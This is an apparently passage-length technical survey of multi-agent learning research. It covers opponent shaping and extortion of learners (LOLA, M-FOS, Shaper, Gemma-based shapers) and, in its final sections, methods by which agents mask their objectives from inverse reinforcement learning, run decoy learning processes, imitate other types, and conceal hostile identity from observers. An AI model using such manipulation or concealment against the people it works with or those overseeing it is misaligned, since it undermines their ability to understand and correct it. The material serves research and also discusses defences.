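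Data about a population can save a counterpart many rounds with the individual. In the matching game, 200 rounds against a counterpart that tossed a coin were enough to estimate the learning rate α with a standard error of about 0.08. If learning rates in a population have a standard deviation of 0.08, guessing the population average is as accurate, on average, as watching the individual for 200 rounds. If the standard deviation is twice as large, guessing the average is as accurate as watching for about 50 rounds. A counterpart that tried to estimate a person's learning rate without such data could easily use up the whole 100-trial task before it could exploit the estimate.

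Observing the individual is still useful for tracking their internal state. In Dan and Loewenstein's simulations, reacting to the Q-learner's choices raised the share of target choices from 64% to 70%. The learner's rule and parameters were already known, so all of the improvement came from tracking what it had chosen and experienced.

A short record of an individual may be enough for this. In *Using deep learning to predict human decisions*, 965 people played 150 rounds of a game with four options whose rewards changed slowly. A network was trained on these games to predict a person's next choice from only their previous four choices and rewards. Four rounds contain little information about someone's long-term habits, but the network has already learned something about how people tend to react to recent rewards.

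Population data is less useful when the target is unusual. Dezfouli and colleagues used Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to recruit both the people who played the trust game for training and those who faced the adversaries, so the two groups probably had much in common. A person who reacted to rewards very differently from the training group might be much harder to steer, just as the Q-learner was when it faced the adversary trained on people. The average results don't show how many such people there were.

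## Artificial agents that infer how a co-player adapts

Dezfouli and colleagues trained their adversaries on a model of people because training on real people would have been too slow. If the learner is a program, another agent can often practise against it directly, thousands of times. Researchers have used this access to build agents for *opponent shaping*, which means choosing moves to influence how another agent learns.

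Most of their experiments use the iterated prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time in each round whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a player 1 point and gives the other player 2. On the usual scale, each player gets −1 if both cooperate and −2 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the cooperator gets −3. Defecting always scores higher within a single round, but in repeated play each player can reward the other for cooperating.

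A player's *policy* gives its probability of cooperating in each situation. A *memory-one* policy has five such probabilities, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round.

### What LOLA has to know

Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, introduced a method known as LOLA. It assumes that the other player is a *naive learner*, which treats its opponent as fixed and adjusts its policy in whatever direction raises its own payoff fastest. Let θ¹ be the parameters of the counterpart's policy and θ² those of the learner's, and let V¹ and V² be their expected total payoffs. The learner's next step is then

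Δθ² = η ∂V²/∂θ².

An ordinary agent would try to increase V¹(θ¹, θ²), its payoff against the learner's current policy. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase V¹(θ¹, θ² + Δθ²), its payoff after the learner has taken its next step. Since that step depends on θ¹, the LOLA agent can change its own policy to influence what the learner learns. For small steps, this adds a shaping term to its usual update:

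δη (∂V¹/∂θ²)ᵀ (∂²V²/∂θ²∂θ¹).

Here δ is the LOLA agent's own step size. The first derivative measures how much each of the learner's parameters affects the LOLA agent, and the second measures how the LOLA agent's parameters change the direction of the learner's update.

To calculate this term, the agent needs the learner's payoffs, current policy and learning rate, and it has to be right that the learner follows its payoff gradient. It doesn't need the learning rate and the size of the payoffs separately, because only their product appears, but it does need to get that product right. An agent that thinks η is twice its true value doubles the shaping term and gives up too much immediate payoff for influence it doesn't have. (This argument, and every calculation in this section for which no source is named, is original.)

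In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, pairs of naive learners ended up defecting and scored about −2 each. Pairs of LOLA agents learned something close to tit-for-tat, in which a player cooperates first and then copies the other's last move.

### Estimating the policy but assuming the rule

Foerster and colleagues also built a version for an agent that cannot see the other player's parameters. The agent watches the other player's actions, finds the parameters that make those actions most probable, and uses these estimates in the shaping term. They tested this in a grid-world social dilemma where both players' policies were recurrent neural networks. The agents still learned to cooperate when they had to estimate each other's policies.

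An agent that estimates a policy this way needs many observations while the policy stays fixed. If a situation arises in 2% of rounds, estimating an action probability near 0.5 with a standard error of 0.05 takes about 5,000 rounds. This is manageable when the learner updates only after a large batch of games, as many artificial agents do, but not when it updates after every move.

The estimate also covers only the learner's current policy. *Proximal Learning With Opponent-Learning Awareness* (2022) describes opponent modelling as removing the need for access to the other player's parameters, but the agent still has to assume the learning rule and the learning rate. *COLA* (2022) calls the assumed rate the look-ahead rate and notes that it may differ from the true one, but sets the two equal in its analysis for simplicity.

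When two LOLA agents meet, each wrongly assumes that the other is a naive learner. They cooperate anyway in the prisoner's dilemma, but the same mistake leads to heavy losses in the game of chicken, where both players lose 100 points if neither swerves. *Model-Free Opponent Shaping* (Lu, Willi and colleagues, 2022) reports that a LOLA agent tends to head straight on to teach its opponent to swerve, and that two of them averaged −85.96 points. Cooperation between LOLA agents is therefore poor evidence that either has a correct model of how the other learns.

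One variant estimates the opponent's learning step directly from observed play. *Opponent Learning Awareness and Modelling in Multi-Objective Normal Form Games* (2020) studies games in which each outcome has several kinds of payoff and a player doesn't know how its opponent weighs them. An agent can't calculate the opponent's gradient without those weights, so it estimates the step with Gaussian processes, which fit smooth functions to data. These agents behaved much like ones with full information, but the paper cautions that a real opponent may not learn as the agent expects.

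### Modelling the course of learning

In *Learning to Model Opponent Learning*, Davies, Tian and Wang (2020) tried to learn from data how an opponent learns. In their game, Keep-Away, an attacker tries to reach one of two landmarks while a defender, who doesn't know which landmark is the goal, tries to stop the attacker. The attacker's policy stays fixed during an episode and changes between episodes.

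The defender's model has two parts that match this schedule. One neural network summarises each completed episode, and another uses each summary to update a representation of the attacker. This update stands in for the attacker's learning rule. The defender predicts the attacker's next action from the updated representation and the events so far in the current episode.

Davies and colleagues let attackers and defenders learn together in several runs, each lasting until both had settled. They then trained the model to predict the attackers' actions throughout each run. A co-player that meets a learner only once has no such runs to train on.

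Averaged over 15 runs, the full model predicted actions more accurately than a version that didn't track the attacker's learning, and more accurate predictions were associated with better defence. The defender performed badly with an untrained model.

It is less clear that the model captured a learning rule. All the attackers used the same algorithm, so attackers at the same stage of training probably behaved alike. A model given only the episode number might have predicted them well without representing how a particular experience changes an attacker. Comparing the full model with this simpler one would help to settle the question. The defender also used its predictions to respond to the attacker, not to change what the attacker learned.

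### Practising on the learner itself

Lu and colleagues used a different approach, model-free opponent shaping (M-FOS), which does not specify the learner's update rule. It treats a long series of learning steps as one large game. In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS takes both players' current policies as input and chooses its own next policy. The learner then updates, and M-FOS chooses again. After 100 updates, a standard reinforcement-learning or evolutionary method adjusts M-FOS to raise its total payoff over the series. The process then repeats with new learners.

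In these experiments, M-FOS observes the learner's policy directly. The learner carries nothing else from one update to the next, so M-FOS doesn't have to infer its internal state. M-FOS still has to learn by trial and error how the learner responds. The table shows average scores per round.

| Counterpart | Learner | Counterpart's score | Learner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| LOLA | Naive learner | −1.30 | −1.52 |
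| M-FOS | Naive learner | −0.51 | −2.14 |
| M-FOS | LOLA | −0.73 | −2.09 |

LOLA had a perfect model of the naive learner but did much worse than M-FOS, which had none. Lu and colleagues suspect this is because LOLA looks only one step ahead. M-FOS began by playing tit-for-tat until the learner had become cooperative. It then alternated between defecting and rewarding the learner just enough to keep it cooperating.

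The scores imply that the naive learner cooperated about 95% of the time and M-FOS about 40%. The learner would have done slightly better by never adapting and always defecting, which would have guaranteed it −2.

The result against LOLA is less secure. Lu and colleagues trained M-FOS in two ways and reported the better score for each pairing. The evolutionary method produced the −0.73 in the table. With the other method, M-FOS scored −1.03 and LOLA −1.02, so neither exploited the other.

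### Extortion without a model of learning

Much of this exploitation is possible without knowing how the learner updates. Suppose the counterpart cooperates with 60% probability after the learner cooperates, and never after the learner defects. Each time the learner cooperates, it loses 1 point and gains 1.2 on average from the counterpart's response. A learner that notices this will eventually cooperate all the time and earn −1.8 per round, only slightly more than under mutual defection. The counterpart earns −0.6, well above the −1 it would get from mutual cooperation.

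Press and Dyson discovered a family of fixed strategies like this one in 2012. These strategies are called *extortion* strategies because the learner does best by giving in, although most of the gain goes to its counterpart. The counterpart can design one from the payoffs alone. The learning rate affects only how long the counterpart waits for the learner to give in.

The counterpart does need to know one thing about the rule: whether it credits an action with its later effects. Extortion works only on learners that do this, such as agents that optimise their total payoff over an episode. Exponential weights, as used in the matching game, compares what each action would have earned against the counterpart's actual move. Defecting always earns 1 point more in that comparison, so the learner soon stops cooperating, whatever the counterpart does.

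A learner loses by cooperating with a fixed strategy that returns cooperation less than half the time. Once the learner has settled on its best response, no fixed strategy can therefore earn more than −0.5 per round, and the learner never gets less than −2.

To do better than this, a counterpart has to exploit how slowly the learner adapts. Lu and colleagues tested M-FOS against a modified learner that sees M-FOS's next policy and calculates a near-perfect response before playing. M-FOS then earned −0.71 and played something close to an extortion strategy. Against the ordinary naive learner, M-FOS could defect for a while before the learner adjusted, which pushed the learner's average below −2.

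### Noticing when a learner stops learning

In the prisoner's dilemma, M-FOS observed the learner's policy directly, which a real opponent can rarely do. In *Scaling Opponent Shaping to High Dimensional Games*, Khan, Willi and colleagues (2024) built Shaper, an agent that observes only the course of play. Shaper is a single recurrent network that keeps its memory across episodes, while the learner updates between them. Its memory therefore covers both the events of the current episode, which Khan and colleagues call *history*, and how the learner has changed across episodes, which they call *context*.

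Shaper trains over many trials, each of which pairs it with a new naive learner for many episodes. Its weights change only at the end of a trial, so within a trial it can adapt only by using its memory. In the prisoner's dilemma, it earned −0.1 per round against 20 new learners, which earned −2.8. This is far more than a fixed extortion strategy could earn against a learner that had found its best response.

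To test whether Shaper used what it had seen of the learner's changes, Khan and colleagues made the learner stop updating after two episodes. After that, the best plan is to stop shaping and exploit the learner's frozen policy. Shaper defected, whether or not the frozen learner was cooperative, and earned −0.8. A version without context did not adapt and earned −1.25.

This is direct evidence that Shaper reacts to whether its opponent is still learning. But noticing that a policy has stopped changing is much easier than recognising a different learning rule, and the test doesn't show how Shaper would respond if its opponent learned more slowly.

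Khan and colleagues compared Shaper in matching pennies with a version whose memory they reset after each episode. When episodes were very short, Shaper earned 0.5 per round and the reset version earned nothing. When episodes lasted 100 rounds, both earned 0.5 per round. A long episode gives the agent enough moves to work out the learner's current policy, so it doesn't need to remember earlier episodes.

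A high score doesn't always show that an agent has inferred how its co-player learns. In the Coin Game, two players collect coloured coins on a grid, and a player loses 2 points whenever the other takes a coin of their colour. Khan and colleagues found that a trained agent could hold back a new learner's progress just by reaching all the coins first. They also found that the positions of the players and coins often reveal who has just defected. The Good Shepherd, an older agent with no memory, scored about as well as Shaper. M-FOS had also beaten a standard learner in this game, 44.26 to −24.62, but for the same reasons, that result doesn't show that it inferred how its opponent was learning.

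### The cost of practice

An agent that isn't given the learner's rule has to find out by experience how the learner responds, which can take an enormous amount of practice. Fung, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Sample Complexity of Opponent Shaping*, analysed a simplified version of M-FOS that stores a separate entry for each situation instead of using a neural network. Their bound on the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of states and actions in the underlying game. They found the same exponential growth in experiments with matching pennies.

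This is because each "situation" in the larger game is a pair of complete policies. If we round every probability in a memory-one policy to one of ten values, each player has 100,000 possible policies, which makes ten billion pairs. The counterpart can follow each pair with any of 100,000 policies, so there are 10¹⁵ combinations to learn about. If each policy had to cover two more situations, that number would grow a millionfold.

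Fung and colleagues prove this exponential bound only for a method that learns about every combination separately. A neural network can use the response to one policy to predict responses to similar policies, so it may need far fewer samples.

Knowing how the learner updates makes its next move much easier for the counterpart to predict. Specifying one of 100,000 possible starting policies takes only about 17 bits, and Naor and Rothblum's method can predict the next move after a number of rounds proportional to that figure. The counterpart would still have to calculate a good plan, but it could do so without further experiments on the learner.

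Even with neural networks, agents need a lot of practice. *Leading the Pack* (Souly, Willi and colleagues, 2023) extended Shaper to games with three to five players. Each trial lasted 1,000 episodes of 100 rounds. Shaper was trained with an evolutionary method that tries 100 variants at a time, so each of its many generations took at least ten million rounds. Shaper also became less effective as the number of players rose. It exploited its co-players in every three-player game, but its results in larger groups were mixed.

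### Inferring a co-player within one game

All the shaping agents above face opponents that change their parameters between episodes. Many modern AI systems can also adapt without changing their parameters, by responding to what has already happened in the current interaction. Researchers call this *in-context learning*. Such an agent's parameters contain its learning rule, and its memory of the current game is its internal state.

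In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) trained recurrent sequence models to play a 100-round prisoner's dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learning agent and half against a player with a random memory-one policy. It had to infer from the moves alone which kind of opponent it was facing.

The random players never learn, so against them the agent only has to infer a policy. If all four outcomes occurred equally often, it would see each about 25 times in a game and could estimate each probability with a standard error of about 0.1. It can respond sooner than that because it learned in training what kinds of player to expect. When Weis and colleagues tested an agent trained only on random players, it moved towards the best response to each of several fixed strategies within a single game.

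This ability to adapt also makes the agent exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze the parameters of such an agent and trained a new agent against it. The frozen agent could still adapt during each game, but always by the same rule, and the new agent learned to extort it.

Weis and colleagues trained extorting agents with two methods. In *predictive policy improvement*, the agent predicts how the game will continue, including the co-player's moves, and favours actions that lead to higher predicted rewards. The other is a standard reinforcement-learning method. They add 2 points to every payoff on the usual scale, so mutual cooperation pays 1 and the limit for a fixed strategy against a best response is 1.5. The extorting agent trained with predictive policy improvement took the larger share of the rewards but earned about 0.9 per round, slightly less than it would have from full cooperation.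 The agent trained with the standard method earned about 1.25 against a frozen agent trained the same way. Because the two methods differ in both the extorting agent and its target, the scores don't show whether one method produces better exploiters or targets that are easier to exploit.

When Weis and colleagues trained two extorting agents against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained with predictive policy improvement went on to cooperate, but some pairs trained with the standard method later fell back into defection. In the full experiment, which included random players throughout, agents trained by either method learned to cooperate.

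Two ablations, each removing one ingredient, show how much cooperation depends on inference. In one, the researchers told each agent whom it was facing, giving it either the random player's exact probabilities or a signal that the opponent was another learner. In the other, they removed the random players from training. The agents ended up defecting in both cases.

Their explanation is that an agent that knows its opponent's identity has no need to adapt during the game, because it can learn one response for random players and another for learners. The other learner then has no adaptation to influence during the game, so the pressure that led to cooperation disappears. Without random players, the agents never learn to adapt to different opponents.

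The first ablation is more convincing because the agents still faced the same mixture of opponents. For predictive policy improvement, removing the random players also changed the agents' pretraining data from games between random memory-one players to random sequences of actions, so either change could have contributed to the result.

### Language models as shapers and learners

Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents*, tested shaping with copies of a small language model, the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2. The models played by producing a single word or letter for each move. One copy was a naive learner that updated after every 20-round episode. The other, the shaper, updated only after five episodes. The shaper's prompt included the last round's outcome and a running count of each outcome, but nothing about the learner's rule or parameters.

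In their version of the prisoner's dilemma, each player scores 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection, while a lone defector scores 4 and the cooperator 0. Two naive learners ended up with 1 each. When a shaper played a naive learner, the shaper scored 3.96 and the learner 0.10. The learner therefore cooperated in almost every round, and the shaper in only about 3% of them.

A fixed strategy could earn at most about 3.67 here against a learner that had found its best response, so the learner was clearly not responding well. It may have got stuck because a learner that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, and so gets little evidence that defecting would score higher. The scores come from games played after training, so they don't show how long the learner would have kept cooperating if it had continued to learn.

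The shaper earned 0.99 per round in matching pennies, where a learner can guarantee itself an average of zero by tossing a coin. A naive learner did no better in either game when given a count of past outcomes within each episode, so the extra information alone doesn't explain the shaper's success. Shaping could also benefit both players. In a stag hunt, two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a learner earned about 3.96 each.

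Garcia Segura and colleagues also tried three other learners in each of their three competitive games. These learners started out choosing one of the actions about 75%, 50% and 25% of the time. In the prisoner's dilemma, the shapers' average scores stayed between 3.95 and 3.99. But a new shaper was trained for each learner, sometimes with adjusted training settings, and all the learners used the same learning algorithm. The results show that the training procedure works from different starting points, but not that a finished shaper can exploit a learner it wasn't trained against.

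### Facing an unfamiliar learner

An agent in a real game may have no chance to practise against its opponent beforehand. The table compares what each method infers about the co-player and how far it was tested on learners other than those it was trained against or assumed.

| Method | What it works out about the co-player | Practice beforehand | Test | Tried on other ways of learning? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
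| LOLA with opponent modelling | Current policy; assumes the rule and rate | None | Learns during play | Yes, for LOLA in general |
| LeMOL (Davies and colleagues' model) | A running summary of the attacker's learning | Several complete courses of learning | 15 runs | No |
| M-FOS in the prisoner's dilemma | Nothing explicit; sees the current policy | Batches of up to 4,096 learners, 100 updates each | New learners, 100 updates each | No; trained separately for each rule |
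| Shaper | Nothing explicit; remembers earlier episodes | Many trials with new learners | One trial with each of 20 new learners | Yes, a learner that stops and other shapers |
| Predictive policy improvement | The co-player's likely next moves | About 80 million rounds | Single games of 100 rounds | No |
| Language-model shaper | Nothing explicit; sees counts of outcomes | About 100,000 to 150,000 rounds with the same learner | 2,000 rounds per pair | No |

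The count for the language-model shaper assumes that each training epoch is one trial of five episodes in five parallel games.

In a tournament against several learning algorithms from earlier research, LOLA earned the highest average payoff in the prisoner's dilemma. A wrong assumption about the opponent's learning rule can therefore still be good enough, at least when the opponent roughly follows the payoff gradient. The same assumption can fail badly in other games, as LOLA's collisions in chicken show.

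In a harder test of Shaper, Khan and colleagues trained several shaping agents on naive learners and then made them play one another in a grid version of the prisoner's dilemma. The agents' parameters stayed fixed, but those with memory could still change their behaviour during the trial in ways that naive learners do not. Shaper had earned 22.44 per episode against naive learners. It earned 28.61 against the Good Shepherd, which has no memory, but only 7.32 against M-FOS, not much more than the 5.56 that two naive learners earn against each other.

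Similarly, the adversaries trained on people lost most of their advantage when they faced a different kind of learner. An agent that practises on one learning rule can become very good at exploiting it without learning to recognise another.

Practising against many learning rules would help, and identifying the right one during play need not take much extra work. If a counterpart had prepared a good plan for each of 16 kinds of learner, it would need only four bits to choose among them. But it would still need millions of rounds to prepare the plans, and the plans would be of little use against a learner unlike any of the 16. The counterpart would also have to find out which learner it was facing before a failed attempt at exploitation taught that learner to defect.

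## Distorting behaviour on purpose to mislead an observer

An agent that knows an observer is studying its choices can change some of them to give a false impression. The altered choices are usually worse for the agent than the ones it would otherwise have made. The distortion may stop working once the observer knows about it.

### Making the true objective look unlikely

*Inverse reinforcement learning* means inferring an agent's goals from its actions. *Inverse-Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pattanayak, Krishnamurthy and Berry, 2022) studies how an agent can defeat this inference. Its example is a radar that adjusts its signal to changing conditions while its target tries to infer the radar's strategy from the adjustments.

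The observer uses a test that economists developed for shoppers. In round k the agent faces a list of prices αₖ and buys a bundle of goods βₖ that uses up its budget. Krishnamurthy (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization*, sets out the underlying result, Afriat's theorem. The purchases fit the maximisation of some increasing utility function exactly when there are numbers φₖ and positive numbers λₖ such that, for every pair of rounds k and s,

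φₛ ≤ φₖ + λₖ αₖ·(βₛ − βₖ).

Here φₖ is the agent's utility in round k, and λₖ is the utility of an extra dollar in that round. A bundle the agent could not afford may be better than the one it bought, but at most by the utility of the extra dollars it would have needed.

Usually many sets of numbers satisfy the inequalities, and each gives a utility function that fits the purchases. An observer that wants a single estimate may pick one near the middle of the range. The agent therefore tries to choose purchases that put its true utility at the edge. The amount by which the true utility satisfies the inequalities is its *margin*.

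Suppose an agent has $4 and gets utility ln(xy) from x units of one good and y of another. At prices of $1 and $2, it buys 2 units of the first and 1 of the second. When the prices swap, it buys 1 and 2. Each bundle would have cost $5 in the other round, $1 over budget. An extra dollar is worth 0.5 in utility and both bundles are equally good, so each inequality holds with 0.5 to spare. The agent can reduce this margin by buying the two goods in closer to equal quantities.

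| Masking | Purchases at prices of $1 and $2 | Margin | Fall in xy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 and 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Half | 1.67 and 1.17 | 0.25 | 2.8% |
| Full | 1.33 and 1.33 | 0 | 11% |

(This calculation, and every other one in this section for which no source is named, is original. The table assumes that the agent would spread an extra dollar in proportion to its current purchases, which keeps λ at 0.5.)

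Half masking harms the agent only about a quarter as much as full masking, because the agent starts at its best choice, where small changes do little harm. With full masking, it looks like someone who wants the two goods in equal numbers whatever their prices. An observer who believed this would expect it to buy one of each at prices of $1 and $3, but its best choice is 2 units of the $1 good and 0.67 of the $3 good.

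In the current version that Krishnamurthy describes, the agent chooses a masking level between 0 and 1, then looks for the purchases within its budget that reduce the margin by at least that fraction with the smallest total loss of utility. The problem is not convex, so the agent can expect to find only a local optimum. The main theorem of Pattanayak and colleagues concerns hiding the agent's budget instead. The observer controls the agent's utility, for example by sending interference, and tries to infer its spending limit. The agent misleads the observer by deliberately breaking that limit. In their 100-round radar simulation, higher masking levels required larger violations.

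Both versions measure masking by the margin, not by the observer's error, so masking that protects the agent against one method of inference may not protect it against another. In the example, an observer might assume that the agent's utility is a weighted sum of ln x and ln y and estimate the weights from average spending. Under full masking, the agent spends a third of its money on the first good in one round and two-thirds in the other, so the observer would correctly find equal weights.

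Pattanayak and colleagues also prove a finite-sample result for an agent that measures the observer's utility functions with noise. The probability that it misses its masking target after K rounds is at most

Φ(c/σ)ᴷ,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, σ² is the total variance of the noise, and c depends on the utility functions and on how widely the test's inequalities can vary. If c/σ is 1, the bound after 100 rounds is about 3 in 100 million. If c/σ is 3, it is 87%. The bound is weakest when the noise is small, partly because exceeding the target by any amount counts as a failure. It limits how often the agent misses its own target and doesn't give the number of rounds an observer would need to see through the masking.

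The agent in these methods isn't learning, so it hides a fixed objective or a fixed limit. Pattanayak and colleagues leave the case of an observer who knows about the masking to future work, but the shopping example suggests that such an observer could undo partial masking if they also knew its level. Half masking reduces the difference between the two quantities from 1 to 0.5, so an observer who knows the method and the level can double the difference to recover the agent's true choice. An observer who doesn't know the level can't rule out an honest agent that is less willing to substitute one good for the other. Full masking still works when the observer knows everything about the method, because any agent that treats the two goods alike would buy equal quantities.

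### Running a decoy learning process

A learner that is still searching for its best choice has a different problem, because its search reveals the answer to the observer. Jain and Krishnamurthy (2024), in *Structured Reinforcement Learning for Incentivized Stochastic Covert Optimization*, consider a learner that improves an estimate by repeatedly asking for the slope of a loss function and moving downhill. Outside sources supply the slopes, such as clients whose private data help train a shared model. The learner pays for each query, and a larger payment makes a useful answer more likely. An eavesdropper posing as a client sees the queries and payments but not the answers, and wants the finished model.

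The learner keeps two estimates, a real one and a decoy. In a learning query, it sends the real estimate and uses the answer to improve it. In a decoy query, it sends the decoy and then moves it using an artificial slope. The eavesdropper can separate the queries into two paths and knows that one is real. It sets the probability that a path is real equal to that path's share of the payments so far.

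Jain and Krishnamurthy prove that, under certain conditions, the learner's best policy has thresholds. The learner concentrates on learning while it still needs many useful answers, and on the decoy when it is close to finishing. They tested the method on a model that classifies online comments as toxic or not. The test had 35 clients, and the learner had 100 queries to get 45 useful answers and paid 1 to 3 units per query.

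| Policy | Learner's accuracy | Eavesdropper's accuracy | Total payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert, with variable payments | 90% | 54% | 254 |
| Covert, from their earlier work | 89% | 53% | 290 |
| Learn first, at maximum payment | 91% | 89% | 300 |
| Random | 52% | 53% | 190 |

The test comments were half toxic and half not, so 54% is little better than guessing. The covert policy costs less in total than learning first, but only because learning first always costs the maximum. The decoy has to receive more than half the money (254 units in total) to mislead this eavesdropper. That leaves less than 127 units for useful answers, which cost at least 3⅓ units each on average at the experiment's success rates, so the learner could buy no more than about 38. It therefore probably fell short of its 45 useful answers in most runs, although this did little harm to its accuracy.

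The decoy is safe only if the eavesdropper can't test the two results. The simplest decoy follows a mirror image of the real slopes, and Jain and Krishnamurthy recommend it only when the learner is sure the eavesdropper has no public dataset to check against. Otherwise, they suggest training a separate network on an unbalanced part of the data to produce more plausible slopes. Even that may not be enough, because an eavesdropper with ten labelled comments from a balanced sample could tell a model that is right 90% of the time from one that is right 54% of the time, with less than a 5% chance of error.

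A decoy hides where the learner is heading, which is part of the learner's internal state, but not its update rule. If anything, the decoy has to copy that rule closely. When the learner gets a useless answer, its real estimate doesn't change, so its next learning query repeats the last one. An observer could therefore identify a decoy that moved after every query.

The eavesdropper in this setup knows that one path is a decoy, but it naively picks the path that gets more money. If it also knew that the learner always spends more on the decoy, it could pick the other path and get the model with 90% accuracy. The learner could prevent this by choosing at random which path gets more money. The eavesdropper would then be right half the time, for an average accuracy of about 72%.

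This protection is mainly useful against outsiders. A counterpart in a game often knows what the learner earned, because its own moves determine the learner's payoffs. Decoy moves also affect the learner's own payoffs. In the matching game, each one can lose it a point.

### Behaving like a different type

In *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games*, Gan, Xu and colleagues (2019) study an agent that consistently behaves as another kind of agent would. A ranger patrols one of two conservation areas and a poacher attacks one. The ranger commits to a mixed strategy, and the poacher responds to it. Black-market prices determine whether the poacher is type A or type B, and the ranger considers each equally likely. Each cell gives the payoff from an attack on area 1, then on area 2.

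| Area patrolled | Ranger | Poacher of type A | Poacher of type B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Area 1 | 1, −1 | −1, ⅓ | −1, 1 |
| Area 2 | −1, 0.99 | 3, −1 | 1, −1 |

Against type A, the ranger does best to patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. Both areas are then worth 0 to the poacher. In the model, the poacher breaks ties in the ranger's favour, so it attacks area 1 and the ranger earns 0.5. Against type B, the ranger does best to split its time equally between the areas, and both players earn 0.

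If the poacher is honest, one test is enough to identify its type. When the ranger assigns 60% of its patrols to area 1, type A prefers to attack area 1 and type B prefers area 2. But a type-A poacher can pretend to be type B by attacking area 2. The ranger then divides its patrols equally between the areas, which lets the poacher attack area 1 and earn 1 per round instead of 0.

By pretending, the poacher earns −0.2 in each test round instead of 0.6, so it loses 0.8. Over a hundred test rounds it would lose 80 points, which it would recover in 80 rounds of equal patrols. Longer testing therefore deters the poacher from pretending only if few rounds remain afterwards.

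More tests also make the ranger more confident in the wrong answer. Suppose the ranger allows for mistakes and expects type B to attack area 2 in 90% of tests and type A in 10%. Ten attacks on area 2 then raise the odds in favour of type B by a factor of more than three billion. As long as the deception continues, the record is exactly what a real type B would produce, so no statistical method can detect it.

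The ranger does better if it plans for imitation. In Gan and colleagues' approach, it commits in advance to a patrol policy for each apparent type. For type A it keeps the three-quarters patrol. For type B it patrols area 1 very slightly more than half the time, so that a real type B strictly prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher posing as type B must then attack area 2 as well, which earns it −⅓, so it does better by being honest. The ranger earns an average of 0.2475 per round, compared with 0.25 if it knew the poacher's type and 0 if it ignored the possibility of deception.

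This works only if the poacher has to keep pretending after the tests. A type-A poacher who could attack area 1 without consequences would still earn about 1. In repeated play, the ranger can return to the three-quarters patrol if it sees such an attack.

Gan and colleagues prove that, with n types, no efficient algorithm can find a policy guaranteed to earn much more than 1/n of the best possible payoff unless P = NP, even if the follower has only three actions. The problem is tractable if the number of types is small and fixed, or if the leader may randomise over the treatments it promises and requires honesty to be every type's best option.

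Deception doesn't always hurt the leader, the player who commits first. In a prisoner's dilemma, the follower can gain by pretending to prefer mutual cooperation. The leader then feels safe to cooperate, and both do better than if they had both defected.

When the follower can imitate a wide range of types, the leader may learn nothing useful. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, find that manipulation normally leads a defender to its *maximin* strategy, the one with the highest payoff it can guarantee against any opponent. The defender could have calculated this strategy without observing the attacker. In the poaching example, the maximin strategy is to patrol area 1 about 49.9% of the time, almost exactly what the deceived ranger does. *Optimally Deceiving a Learning Leader in Stackelberg Games* (2020) treats the follower's choice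 of deception as an optimisation problem, both when the leader learns from the follower's best responses and when it learns from payoffs revealed in play.

Imitation hides a fixed objective very well. The no-regret learner in Zhang and colleagues' impossibility theorem also uses it, moving as it would in Game 1 although it has the payoffs of Game 2. Imitation doesn't hide an update rule in the same way, because a learning rule is only a way of responding to experience, whereas a poacher has its payoffs whether or not it reveals them. A learner that always moved as though its learning rate were 0.01 would, for the counterpart's purposes, have that learning rate.

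Imitating another rule therefore conceals something only if the learner may later stop imitating it. In the matching game, a learner could privately track what a rate of 0.1 would recommend while playing as though its rate were 0.01. If the counterpart always played Left, this learner would miss about 38 of the first 100 rounds instead of about 7, giving up some 31 points for the chance to surprise the counterpart later. A counterpart that suspected this could include such learners in its list of candidates, but it couldn't tell them from slow learners by their moves until they switched.

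### Hiding a task among ordinary behaviour

The type-A poacher benefits when the ranger treats it as type B, so it can keep imitating type B until it gets its reward. Other agents can't reach their goal without doing something that ordinary agents rarely do. *Identity Concealment Games* (Karabag, Ornik and Topcu, 2021) analyses a hostile player that must win a game while looking as much as possible like an ordinary one. For example, an attacker may want to overload a server with requests that could have come from a normal client.

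Both players know how an average non-hostile player behaves. The hostile player chooses its policy to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence between its games and those of the average player, subject to winning with probability 1. Its opponent tries to maximise the same divergence. Karabag and colleagues prove that, if the hostile player can be certain of winning without fully revealing that it is hostile, the game has an equilibrium in which both players' choices depend only on the current state.

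In one example, an evader flees a pursuer on a grid of streets where each junction is occupied half the time. An occupied junction stops the pursuer, but the evader can cross it illegally. An ordinary evader illegally crosses 20% of the occupied junctions it reaches and speeds through 20% of the clear ones. The table shows how the hostile evader behaves in equilibrium and how much evidence each of its moves gives against it on average.

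| Distance in blocks | Evader's junction | Pursuer's junction | Hostile evader's behaviour | Evidence per move (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clear | Clear | Speeds 35% of the time | 0.10 |
| 1 | Clear | Clear | Speeds 51% of the time | 0.28 |
| 1 | Occupied | Occupied | Crosses illegally 26% of the time | 0.02 |
| 1 | Occupied | Clear | Always crosses illegally | 1.64 |

The evader behaves almost normally when the pursuer is stuck and takes a conspicuous risk when it might otherwise be caught. Two moves in the second situation provide about 3.3 nats of evidence on average, enough for odds of more than 20 to 1.

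Because this is an equilibrium, the hostile player has already allowed for an opponent that knows about the concealment. It still can't hide forever, because evidence accumulates from game to game unless the divergence is zero. In the server example, a second game made attackers easier to detect. So did a better choice of when to accept requests, which let the server probe clients by steering them into states where attackers and ordinary clients behave differently.

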